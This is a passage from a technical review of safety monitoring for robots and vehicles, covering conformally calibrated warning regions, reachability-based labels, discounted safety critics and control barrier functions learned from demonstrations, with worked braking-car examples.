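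If the person stops a 26th run from the same source as the others, the 26 error states are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new state's distance to its nearest neighbour is then equally likely to have any rank among the 26 such distances, so it has a 21/26, or 81%, chance of being among the lowest 21. Adding the new state could shorten an old error state's distance by becoming its nearest neighbour. The method uses the original distances, which are never shorter, so any error makes the radius too large. Feldman and colleagues prove that, averaged over possible sets of 25 runs, the region contains between 80% and 87.7% of future error states.

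The number of unsafe runs limits how low the target miss rate can be. Since k can't exceed N, the lowest possible miss rate with 25 unsafe runs is 1/26, or 3.8%, and a target of 1% requires at least 99. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* describes an earlier method that tunes warning systems with a simulator and also needs about 1/ε data points.

The result extends from single states to whole runs. A run that the person would have stopped gets no alert only if its last state gets none, which has a probability of at most ε. If 52% of runs become unsafe and the miss rate is 20%, at most 10.4% of all runs become unsafe without a warning.

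### The same calculation for the braking car

Suppose a supervisor stops five runs of the braking car, all at 20 m/s.

| Distance from the wall at the stop | Distance to the nearest other stop |
|---|---|
| 44 m | 2 m |
| 46 m | 1 m |
| 47 m | 1 m |
| 50 m | 3 m |
| 55 m | 5 m |

For a target miss rate of one in three, k is 6 × 2/3 = 4. The fourth smallest distance is 3 m, so the region extends from 41 m to 58 m.

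A car travelling at 20 m/s and 20 m from the wall is certain to crash, but it is outside this region because no recorded run got that far, so there is no error state nearby. This matters if a run starts close to the wall, but not if every run starts far away and has to cross the region first.

Feldman and colleagues prefer a version that also uses states from the safe runs, because it raises fewer false alarms with the same guarantee. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest error state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state, and a low score triggers the alert. Suppose the safe runs reached 60 m at 20 m/s before the car began to brake. With the same calibration, the alert then triggers at every distance below about 50 m, including 20 m. The stop at 55 m no longer triggers it, which is within the allowed miss rate of one in three.

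### Quadcopters with automatic labels

Feldman and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with a nine-number state, whose controller had no information about the obstacles in the room. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of runs. The program stopped each run on collision, so no person had to label them. With a warning system trained on 25 crashes and a 20% target, the quadcopter had no collisions in 50 further runs. In a larger test with 20 separate sets of training data, the share of crashes that came without a warning stayed within the theoretical limit. A random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, performed about as well when it gave equal total weight to safe and unsafe examples. The other standard classifiers did worse.

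The guarantee alone would not have prevented these crashes, because the error states were collisions and an alert at the moment of impact would have counted as a success. The warnings came earlier because the region extends some distance around each recorded crash. But calibration sets that distance to cover future crash states, without accounting for how long the quadcopter takes to turn.

Stopping at every alert keeps the quadcopter from reaching its goal, so Feldman and colleagues also used the region to change how it flew. When its planned path entered the region, a backup controller steered it towards a recorded safe run. With a 10% target, collisions fell from 52% to 14% of 50 runs. When the region was treated as an obstacle at all times, 32% of runs ended in collision, or 30% with a softer penalty. With a safety critic, a network trained to predict future failure, 50% did. However,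 they had only 25 crashes to train the critic on, while the original method uses several hundred and then keeps learning from new experience.

The constrained controller failed for much the same reason as the early Road Runner Blocker. Because the controller avoided the flagged region, its remaining crashes all happened outside that region, clustered at the corners of the obstacles. The backup method avoids this problem by using the original controller until an alert, so the states visited before then still resemble the calibration data.

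### Quadcopters with human labels

Human labels were used in an experiment where a quadcopter had to fly through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped those that seemed unlikely to make it through, labeling 45 unsafe. The team repeatedly fitted the warning system to 30 of the unsafe runs and 100 safe ones, then tested it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below the target for every image compression method. Simple statistical compression led to fewer false alarms than a large pretrained image model, probably because the statistical method had been fitted to this scene.

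For the hardware test, a researcher watched 100 simulated flights through a furnished room and stopped 52 because the quadcopter flew too low over a table or tried to go under it, passed through a ladder, or went too near or under a gate. To reduce the rate of unsafe flights to about 5%, the team chose a miss rate of 0.05/0.52 = 9.6%. They then flew the modified controller 30 times in the real room, five times on each of six routes. The quadcopter flew higher over the table and did not go through the ladder. Its risk score mostly stayed below the alert threshold but sometimes exceeded it, which had not happened in simulated flights with the same controller. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the real machine.

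The original controller flew only in simulation, so the hardware test does not directly compare the two controllers in the air. It does show that labels from simulated video can change a real quadcopter's flight in the way the labeller intended. "Too low over the table" is also a judgement about margin, since a quadcopter in that position may well be able to climb away.

### What the miss rate measures

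The guarantee covers agreement with the labeller on runs of the policy the labeller watched, not how much of the backward reachable set the region covers. Suppose a supervisor who overestimates the brakes stops every 20 m/s run about 35 m from the wall. The calibrated region will contain the promised share of future stops, but at each of those points the car can no longer avoid the wall. With more runs, the region would reproduce the supervisor's mistake more precisely. The miss rate also excludes any run that the supervisor wrongly considered safe.

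The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. The number of recoverable states the region flags depends on both the labels and the distance measure, and researchers have to determine it separately.

The theorem's guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs a person might have labelled. For a related method that reserves separate data for calibration, the share of error states missed varies between sets in a known way. With 25 calibration runs and a target of missing 20%, the standard deviation would be nearly 8 percentage points. Feldman and colleagues' simulations show similar variation, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. A particular robot could therefore miss 25% or 30% of its error states without contradicting the theorem.

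New conditions can raise the miss rate much further. Feldman and colleagues prove that it is at most

ε + N/(N + 1) × (2δ − δ²),

where δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In one simulation, they changed how often the quadcopter started on each side of a room, and so which obstacles it tended to hit. If the training data included crashes on both sides, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target for every mixture. The theoretical limit was much looser, at 77% for a move from an even split to starts on one side only. But when one side was missing from the training data, the miss rate rose steeply as starts on that side became more common, almost as far as the limit allowed.

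By the same analysis, a region fitted to one person may not cover another's stops if the two have different ideas of danger. Feldman and colleagues recommend checking for this before pooling the data. If the two disagree, keeping both regions and alerting when the robot enters either one preserves the guarantee for each person but causes more false alarms.

### Moving the label earlier

Researchers can shift labels earlier if they come too late. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a warning system for test pilots flying aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. A simulated manoeuvre fails when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the program places the unsafe label 0.25 seconds earlier to give the pilot time to react. A simple linear model predicts the aircraft's outputs 0.25 seconds ahead, and the classifier then compares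 the prediction with past cases. With 50 unsafe simulated runs, the share of failures without a timely alert stayed below the target. Classifying the recent measurements without predicting ahead produced more false alarms.

The 0.25-second fear radius was chosen for the pilot's benefit and does not depend on whether the aircraft can still recover. The tests counted timely alerts but did not simulate what happened when the pilot aborted. Labels based on this fixed interval would match the backward reachable set only if every failure became unavoidable exactly 0.25 seconds before it occurred.

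### Labels computed by reachability

A program could replace the human labeller in calibration by stopping each run as it enters a computed backward reachable set. The same formula would then give a region that contains the chosen share of this policy's entry points. Computing the set would require a map and a model of the dynamics during training, but the robot would not need either afterwards.

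*Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation* (Toufighi, 2024) uses reachability to label its training data, though without this calibration. The robot is small and wheeled, with a camera and a top speed of 0.6 m/s. In training, a solver uses a full map of a scanned office building to compute the backward reachable set for the robot's position, heading and speed, allowing for small disturbances. The program then places the robot at random, picks points it could reach within six seconds, and plots a path to each. It labels a point unsafe if the path to it enters the backward reachable set. The network receives only the camera image and the robot's speed, and learns a boundary between safe and unsafe points.

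Labels of this kind automatically mark a larger area as unsafe at higher speeds. At 0.6 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 0.4 m/s², the robot needs 45 cm to stop in a straight line, and at half that speed only 11 cm. In Toufighi's examples, the network marks a larger area as unsafe when the robot moves faster, even when the image is the same. Software that only recognises obstacles in an image does not need to account for speed.

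In a part of the building not used for training, the network classified 85.7% of the points correctly. It caught 91.2% of the unsafe points, and 86.7% of the points it flagged were unsafe. About 63% of the test points were therefore unsafe, and the network flagged almost a quarter of the safe ones. The labels were exact apart from errors due to the model and the grid, so most of the network's mistakes must come from learning, including the limits of what a single image can show. Toufighi also ran the network on a real robot, but evaluated it only qualitatively.

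*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) trains a network to predict whether a state leads to an unsafe one, using labels from a verification program or a simulator. It then uses fresh samples to estimate the network's rates of missed danger and false alarm separately, with confidence intervals. The trained network classifies a state in about a millisecond. The estimated rates hold for states drawn in the same way as the test samples, so they give no protection against an agent that seeks out the network's mistakes.

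For machines that are hard to model, researchers can get labels by trying an escape manoeuvre and recording the result. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls a state stoppable if a fixed fallback policy would bring the robot to a safe stop with at least a chosen probability. Without disturbances, correct labels flag every state from which failure is unavoidable, because the fallback can't avoid it either. They also flag states where the fallback fails but a better manoeuvre would have worked. With disturbances, the labels can also miss dangerous states, because a fallback that nearly always succeeds may still fail under the worst disturbance.

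*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) combines two estimators of whether a humanoid robot can stop safely. One is trained on the outcomes of attempted stops, and the other is trained by a Hamilton-Jacobi backup, which passes information about failure from each state to the states before it. The robot tries to stop only if both estimators predict that it can, and otherwise switches to a policy for falling.

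## Safety critics that spread failure labels backwards in time

A safety critic is a network that learns from experience which states lead to failure. A person or sensor marks only the failures themselves, such as a fall or a dropped object, and an update rule spreads those labels to earlier states by setting each state's score from the score of the state that followed it. Unlike a fixed warning interval, such as Lipton and colleagues' fear radius, this method doesn't treat every crash as if it became unavoidable the same number of steps beforehand.

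### Two update rules

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic Q(s, a) to estimate the probability that a robot will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s. Their method, SQRL, uses the rule

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · average of Q(s′, a′).

The label c(s) is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action that the robot's current policy takes there. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives distant failures less weight. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule. When the task policy proposes an action whose score exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a second policy trained to reduce the risk.

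The other rule comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

With γ = 1 and no disturbance, this is the recursion that defines the safety value function. Fisac and colleagues compared its results with analytic and numerical solutions and applied it to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

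The two rules are similar. If ℓ is +1 before failure and −1 at failure, and risk is defined as R = (1 − V)/2, the second rule gives R = 1 at failure and R = γ · (lowest R among the possible next states) everywhere else. The first rule gives the same result, except that it averages over what the policy does next instead of taking the best action.

Learning with either rule requires the discount. Without it, the first rule requires only that an unfailed state's score equal the average score of its successors. For a robot that never falls, any constant risk from 0 to 1 would satisfy this. With γ below 1, the robot's risk must equal γ times itself, so it must be 0. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that discounting also gives the second rule a single solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting guess.

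Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, tried the first rule without a discount on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states from which the robot succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### A chain of doomed states

The discount also makes a state score as safer the more steps it is from failure, even when failure is certain whatever the system does. Along a chain of such states, the first rule gives the failed state a score of 1 and multiplies by γ at each step back, so the state k steps before failure scores γᵏ. The second rule, with the labels +1 and −1, gives the failed state a score of −1. One step earlier the score is (1 − γ) + γ · (−1) = 1 − 2γ, and k steps before failure it is 1 − 2γᵏ.

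| Steps to failure | Q, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.9 | Q, γ = 0.99 | V, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| 6 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.94 | −0.88 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.93 | −0.86 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| 68 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.505 | −0.010 |
| 69 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.4998 | 0.0003 |

If the first critic flags scores above 0.5 and the second flags scores below 0, they flag exactly the same states. At γ = 0.9, both miss a doomed state when failure is seven or more steps away. At γ = 0.99, they miss it when failure is sixty-nine or more steps away. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, those limits are 0.7 and 6.9 seconds. The missed states lie towards the outer edge of the backward reachable set, where a system enters it.

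A threshold of 0 would fix this if risk could be computed exactly. When the system always acts as safely as possible and nothing is random, every recoverable state has a risk of exactly 0 and every doomed state has a risk above 0. But a doomed state's risk can be very small, and no trained network can reliably distinguish 0.001 from 0.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, the predicted risk spreads across the whole space and the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. They tuned γ and the threshold together for each task. For a maze, they used γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, which on the doomed chain flags only the last two states before failure. Their longest look-ahead was eight steps, with γ = 0.85 and a threshold of 0.25, for a gripper lifting a block near a moving obstacle. These settings worked well on those tasks, but a critic with eight steps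 of warning can't find the boundary for a machine that needs forty steps to stop.

A discounted score is also hard to interpret because it combines the likelihood and timing of a violation, as *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves. At γ = 0.9, a score of 0.35 could mean certain failure in ten steps or a 39% chance of failure at the next step, and a supervisor would want to respond differently to each.

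One way around the problem is to label safety as well as failure. Fontanari and colleagues assign 0 to failure and 1 to reaching a target, and give every other state the average value of its successors, with no discount. If every run eventually ends in failure or at the target, a state's value is its probability of reaching the target safely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scores safe arrival but keeps the discount. Without randomness, a state that can arrive safely in k steps scores γᵏ, and a state that cannot avoid failure scores 0. At γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would reject recoverable states seven or more steps from safety, so the discount now causes false alarms instead of missed danger.

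### When the policy is careless

The choice of action makes no difference on the doomed chain, but it does in a recoverable state. Suppose a car has plenty of room to stop, but its careless driver hits the wall ten steps later 60% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the first critic scores this state 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.54 and flags it. The second critic scores the state by the best possible braking from here on, which gives 1, and does not flag it.

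The first critic's alarm is false under the definition of the backward reachable set, but its forecast is correct and would be useful to a passenger who cannot take the wheel. It is less useful in a safety filter with a competent backup policy, because the filter would interrupt a driver it could still rescue later.

Srinivasan and colleagues noticed this problem in training. Early data come from a poor policy, so even a cautious action looks dangerous if the robot usually did something reckless afterwards. They therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it has already blocked the riskiest actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues train theirs on runs that include the recovery policy's interventions. As the recovery policy improves, the average in the first rule moves towards the best case in the second. The scores therefore depend on both the quality of the recovery policy and the machine's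 control authority.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee. They assume that in every state where the robot has not yet failed, some action has a chance of leading to another unfailed state. This removes most of the difficulty, because if nothing is random, no unfailed state is doomed and the backward reachable set is just the failure set. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s violates the assumption. Their experiments do not rely on the assumption.

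Averaging can also hide danger. Suppose that from some state even the best driver crashes 1% of the time because of a rare gust. A worst-case analysis places that state inside the backward reachable set, but the first critic scores it at no more than 0.01, far below most thresholds. The second rule, as written, does not include disturbances. Designers who want the worst case have to add a minimum over disturbances, usually by training an opponent to choose them.

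### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Thananjeyan and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people can more easily say whether a robot has dropped a cup than how close it came to dropping it. But a near miss and a wide miss then get the same label.

In the braking car example, full braking at 20 m/s leaves 10 m to spare from 50 m away and 5 m from 45 m away. A learner given those distances could extrapolate to the boundary at 40 m without a crash. Yes-or-no labels record both runs as "no failure", so the learner can locate the boundary only by crashing from some distances and stopping safely from others. A signed distance also shows a policy which way to move, because the score rises steadily with the room left, whereas yes-or-no labels score every recoverable state the same and give no warning near the boundary.

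However, a signed distance doesn't protect against the discount. Suppose the car updates ten times a second and ℓ is its distance to the wall, negative once the car passes the wall's position. The second rule then gives more weight to the large distances at the start of the run than to the negative ones at the end.

| Discount factor | Boundary at 20 m/s, yes-or-no label | Boundary at 20 m/s, signed distance |
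|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1 m | 13.8 m |
| 0.99 | 40.0 m | 35.0 m |
| True boundary | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |

At γ = 0.99 the yes-or-no label does better, because a doomed car braking fully from 20 m/s always hits the wall within 40 steps, well under the 68 the threshold allows. The signed distance misses the last 5 m. It would miss more if the simulation ended at the impact, because the lowest recorded distance would then be only slightly below zero. Designers can reduce this error by raising γ (at 0.999 the boundary is about 39.5 m) or by calling a state safe only if its value is somewhat above zero.

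Yes-or-no labels are more sensitive to network errors at low γ. With exact values at γ = 0.99, the score drops from 1 at 41 m to about −0.4 at 39 m, which is easy for the network to learn. At γ = 0.9, it drops only from 1 to 0.94, so a small error puts the state on the wrong side of the boundary, even with the ideal threshold.

### Errors in places the robot has not been

Critics also have to score states missing from their training data, where their estimates can be overconfident. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) warn that a critic trained alongside a policy may overestimate the safety of some regions before the policy has settled. They add that it may be hard for a method trained on failure labels to distinguish a safe region from one with little data. To guard against underestimating risk, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher risk estimate.

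In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, for example, a robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. The team recorded 150 successful attempts and 203 failures, trained a safety score on them, and had the robot draw 50 candidate actions at each step. Choosing better-scoring actions generally made the robot safer, but always choosing the top-scoring one did not. The top score was more likely to be wrong because that action was unlike anything in the recordings. The robot did best when it chose the action with the tenth-highest score.

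Thananjeyan and colleagues steer the robot into obstacles before it starts to learn the task, so that the data cover the dangerous regions. For the task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a violation. A program labelled the steps by checking whether any block had tilted by 15 degrees. Performance held up with only 1,000 recorded steps, but fell sharply with fewer or when they skipped this stage.

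They also measured what share of the remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. In the block-lifting task it was at least 95%. In those cases the critic had raised an alarm but the robot failed anyway. Some of those alarms may have come too late, since the count attributes failures after late alarms to the recovery policy. On a physical surgical robot that used a camera to avoid obstacles, the share was zero, so the critic had missed the danger before every collision.

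Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, assume that such errors will occur. They treat the learned policy's output as untrusted advice and put a supervisory controller over the policy, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the network being right.

### Accuracy against computed sets

For small systems, researchers can check a critic against a set computed on a grid. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy did this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) for a Dubins car moving at 1 m/s past an obstacle with a half-metre radius. They trained a critic with the second rule, giving it the car's true position and heading. Its F1 score was 0.987, and a version that worked from camera images through a learned model of the dynamics scored 0.984.

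Those scores look nearly perfect because safe states are common. In the test of the first critic, 22% of the states were truly unsafe, and the critic wrongly classified 1.1% of all states as safe, so it missed 5% of the unsafe states. It also raised false alarms in 1% of the safe states. For 246 of 250 recoverable starting points, its policy kept the car safe. The problem is also easy for a discounted critic, because once a collision is unavoidable, the car hits the obstacle within about 15 steps even if it swerves as hard as it can.

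Accuracy is harder to measure in higher dimensions, where nobody can compute the true set on a grid. Feng and colleagues measured it on a 40-dimensional system that splits into small pieces, each with a computable solution. The set in this test contained the states that could reach a goal rather than a failure, but it involves the same kind of computation. A network trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation alone recovered 38% of the true set. Adding approximate solutions from simulated trajectories raised this to 97%.

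Without that guidance, training went wrong even though both networks had access to the system's equations, which the critics above lack. On a seven-dimensional race car, the network trained on the equation alone reproduced ℓ, so its unsafe set was just the area outside the track. Feng and colleagues' own method had to learn the last moments before the horizon first and then extend further back in time. When they trained on all times at once, the verified safe region shrank to nothing for both the race car and a quadrotor.

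### Comparing the two kinds of critic

Nakamura and colleagues also compared the two rules directly. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Both critics used the same learned model of the dynamics and filtered the same task policy from 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
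| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure probability, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure probability, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety value function | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the threshold of the failure-probability critic almost stopped the robot from working and prevented only three more accidents. The safety value function did better on every measure, but it had 10 accidents against 14 for the looser threshold, a difference that could easily be chance. Nakamura and colleagues had to tune this filter too, so that it stepped in at values below 0.4 rather than below 0. They give no results for other settings, so the comparison does not show which critic is more sensitive to its threshold.

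The failure-probability critic was trained under a policy that always chose the least risky action it could find, so a careless policy cannot explain the difference. The two rules then differ mainly in their labels. One used yes-or-no failures, and the other used a graded score from a failure classifier. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using graded labels than for assuming the best action.

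Srinivasan and colleagues had shown that the threshold can be a useful control when the probabilities are meaningful. In one of their simulations, an agent with noisy movements could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. It took the longer route with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

Critics that predict probabilities have an advantage when outcomes are random. Fontanari and colleagues compared their success-probability critic with LCRL, a reachability critic that trains an opponent to choose the worst disturbance. For ground truth, they ran the same policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states and counted a state as safe if the policy succeeded at least 99% of the time. In a drone race, their critic missed fewer dangers and raised somewhat fewer false alarms at the standard thresholds. LCRL missed as few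 dangers only with a stricter threshold, which raised its false alarm rate above 6%. For the hopping robot, LCRL's median rate of missed danger was about 4% higher.

The false alarms result partly from how the critic is defined, since a worst-case critic should reject states that fail only under very unlucky disturbances. The missed dangers are errors of learning, because if random disturbances make a policy fail more than 1% of the time, the worst disturbance in the same range must also make it fail. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that LCRL's opponent never found the worst disturbance. Their own critic needed far more computing time, about eight and a half hours for the hopping robot compared with six minutes for LCRL.

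The critic also fell short of its stated probability in use. It switched the hopping robot to a backup policy whenever predicted success dropped below 99%, but the robot completed 97.2% of its runs, compared with 90.8% without the filter. The paper attributes the shortfall to the task policy taking the robot into states that were too rare in the critic's training data.

Over long periods, failure probability stops being informative. A robot with a one in a thousand chance of falling at each step has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps and is almost certain to fall eventually, wherever it starts. Jang and colleagues instead learn the long-run rate at which the chance of survival shrinks per step, and a score that ranks states. In four simulated tasks, their method balanced reward and safety better than RESPO, which learns a probability of future violation.

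*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) tested RESPO and RCRL, which uses the second rule, in a grid world with random movement and in a car task. Both led to high probabilities of entering an unsafe state, while the paper's own method did not. Ganai and colleagues had warned that the second rule was built for systems without randomness. In a random system, a policy has some chance of failing from almost every state, so a rule based only on whether failure is avoidable no longer distinguishes between states.

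## Barrier functions learned from data

Designers usually evaluate a safety critic by running the system and counting failures. But they can check a control barrier function against the dynamics one state at a time, without simulating what happens later. The same check works on a region drawn by a person, and it shows what a fixed margin lacks.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h is zero or positive on the states it marks as safe and negative elsewhere. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, state the condition it has to meet as

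max over u of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the best allowed control. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A common choice is a constant times h. If α(h) is h per second, then h may fall by at most 10 units a second when h = 10, by at most 1 when h = 1, and not at all on the edge of the set, where h = 0. A controller that always satisfies this limit keeps h at or above h(0)·e^(−t), which never reaches zero, so the system never leaves the set. Control theorists call such a set invariant.

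If an invariant set contains no failure states, every state in it is recoverable, because the control that keeps the system in the set also keeps it out of failure. With a correct model, a valid barrier function therefore misses no danger, but it can still raise any number of false alarms. Yang and Sibai note that the largest invariant set is the complement of the backward reachable set, and a valid barrier function may mark out any smaller invariant set. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives an extreme case, a method that returns only valid safe sets once it has found a first barrier function but may return an empty one.

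Reachability gives the largest safe set because the safety value function V is itself a barrier function. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) builds on this link. With no time limit, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation implies that the best control never has to let V fall, so the barrier condition holds wherever V is zero or positive.

### Testing a labelled margin

Suppose that, in the braking car example, a person draws a line m metres from the wall and labels everything farther away as safe. The matching function is h = d − m, and its rate of change is −v. Braking does not appear in that expression because it affects the distance only by first changing the speed. On the line, h is zero, so the condition requires −v ≥ 0, which only a stationary car meets, however far from the wall the line is drawn.

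The car's safety value function, h = d − v²/(2a), satisfies the barrier condition because full braking holds h constant, and a rate of change of zero is enough everywhere in the set. Full braking holds h constant because it reduces the stopping distance, v²/(2a), as fast as the remaining distance d shrinks.

A margin can fail this test even when every state it labels safe is recoverable. With full braking at 5 m/s², a 40 m margin gives a car that never exceeds 20 m/s enough room to stop, but every moving car that reaches the 40 m line crosses it. Under the two-second rule, h = d − 2v, full braking changes h at a rate of 10 − v, so the rule passes the test at speeds up to 10 m/s. Between 10 and 20 m/s, the states it labels safe are all recoverable, but a car at the boundary has to enter the flagged region before it stops. Above 20 m/s, the rule labels some unrecoverable states safe.

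Failing the test matters when the label is used to build a safety filter, which chooses, from the controls that satisfy the barrier inequality, the one closest to the proposed control. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, this choice is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. Tayal and colleagues warn that a barrier chosen without regard to control limits can leave the program with no solution. This happens on the 40 m line, where no braking force satisfies the inequality.

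With h = d − v²/(2a) and α(h) = h, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 5 × (1 − h/v) m/s². At 20 m/s, it does not intervene at 60 m, requires 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, and requires the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. Doubling α delays the first intervention to 50 m but leaves the safe set unchanged.

A fixed margin around a hazard, such as a painted line, is adequate for some machines. One of Yang and Sibai's test systems is a robot that sets its velocity directly and can therefore stop at once. Its backward reachable set is just the obstacle, and distance to the obstacle is a valid barrier function.

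Designers sometimes prefer a safe set smaller than the largest one. Robey and colleagues require the inequality to hold slightly outside the safe set too, so that the controller can bring back a system that strays. Under the exact formula, a car moving at 20 m/s and 39 m from the wall has h = −1, and full braking can only keep h at −1 until the car crashes. Under the more cautious h = d − v²/8, a car at the same speed and 49 m from the wall also has h = −1, but full braking raises h by 5 units a second.

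### From samples to a guarantee

Demonstrations are separate points, while the barrier condition concerns every state in a region. Robey and colleagues show how to bridge the gap when the dynamics are known. They take recorded pairs of states and controls from an expert who stayed safe, and surround each recorded state with a small ball of radius ε. The union of the balls is the region in which they want a guarantee. They then sample points from a thin layer around that region and treat them as unsafe. The algorithm looks for the smoothest h that satisfies three kinds of constraint:

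- At recorded states, h is at least γ_safe.
- At sampled points in the surrounding layer, h is at most −γ_unsafe.
- At recorded states, with the control the expert used there, ∇h · f + α(h) is at least γ_dyn.

The positive margins γ extend the result from the samples to the states between them. Suppose h is at most −0.3 at a sample and has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then h is negative at every point closer than 0.3/L to that sample. If every point in the layer is that close to a sample, h is negative throughout the layer. The same argument, with a second constant, covers the dynamics inequality, where the expert's control at the nearest recorded state proves that a suitable control exists.

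In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues used γ_unsafe = 0.3 and spaced the unsafe samples to within 0.033, so the slope of h could be at most 9. For the dynamics, they used γ_dyn = 0.01 and a spacing of 0.0167, so the slope of the dynamics expression could be at most 0.6. They computed the slopes of the learned function and confirmed that it met every condition.

The constraints are hard to satisfy together because h has to drop from γ_safe at the recorded states to −γ_unsafe on the layer without becoming too steep. Robey and colleagues therefore stop requiring h to be positive at recorded states close to the layer, which shrinks the certified set. They also acknowledge that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension, as the number of points in a reachability grid does.

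In this test, a controller supplied the safe trajectories, and the program placed unsafe samples along two circles around them without anyone judging those points to be dangerous. The learned safe set was a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.4, although the specification allowed every state with both coordinates below 1. The area inside the ring also counted as unsafe. Robey and colleagues suggest leaving out unsafe samples in an enclosed area like this if the system can reach failure from it only by first passing through the certified set.

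They used that refinement for two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from a controller with a hand-derived barrier function, started from 400 random positions. People supplied the other by steering both aircraft in a browser game. The program drew the unsafe samples from all states with separation below 0.55, regardless of heading, so the label was a fixed buffer 10% wider than the failure set. People contributed the manoeuvres, and a set that depends on heading had to come from applying the dynamics inequality to them.

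Without the filter, the aircraft would have collided from every starting position tested, and both learned functions kept them apart. The hand-derived function let them pass closer together than the learned functions did. These flights are encouraging, but they don't check every condition, as was done for the two-dimensional system. Training a neural network replaces the constraints with penalties, so the network may violate some of the constraints.

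Robey and colleagues also advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger. A strong escape manoeuvre satisfies the dynamics inequality by a wide margin even if h is not steep, and this is easier in systems with more control authority.

### Uncertain models and a camera

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, relax the need for exact dynamics and an exactly known state. They assume a model with stated error bounds, and require some control to satisfy

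∇h · f̂ + α(h) − ‖∇h‖·(Δ_F + Δ_G·‖u‖) − C·Δ_X ≥ 0.

Here f̂ is the modelled motion, Δ_F bounds the error in the system's motion without control, and Δ_G bounds the error in the effect of the control. Δ_X bounds the error in the estimated state, and C bounds how quickly the other terms change from one state to the next. Every source of uncertainty reduces the margin, as the unknown slope did for the braking car.

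Sampling a layer around the data is hard in many dimensions, so Lindemann and colleagues take their unsafe points from the demonstrations. For each recorded state, the algorithm counts how many others have it among their 200 nearest neighbours. States at the edge of the data have low counts, so the algorithm relabels low-count states as unsafe. In the experiments it relabelled 40% of the recorded states, all of which the expert had passed through safely.

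In the experiments, a car had to keep to its lane in CARLA, a driving simulator. An automatic controller with full knowledge of the state served as the expert, and the data came from a left turn on one course. The model was partly fitted to data, and Lindemann and colleagues set both of its error bounds to 0.1.

On a second course, which had supplied no data, one run with the learned filter ended in a collision even though the filter was given the exact state. Either that run started outside the certified set or one of the theorem's conditions did not hold. Another version received three state variables directly and used a network to estimate the fourth, the car's distance from its path, from dashboard camera images. Its performance was further from the expert's on both courses. The guarantee depends on correct error bounds, and a camera network's error on an unfamiliar road is hard to bound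 in advance.

### Labels from inverse constraint learning

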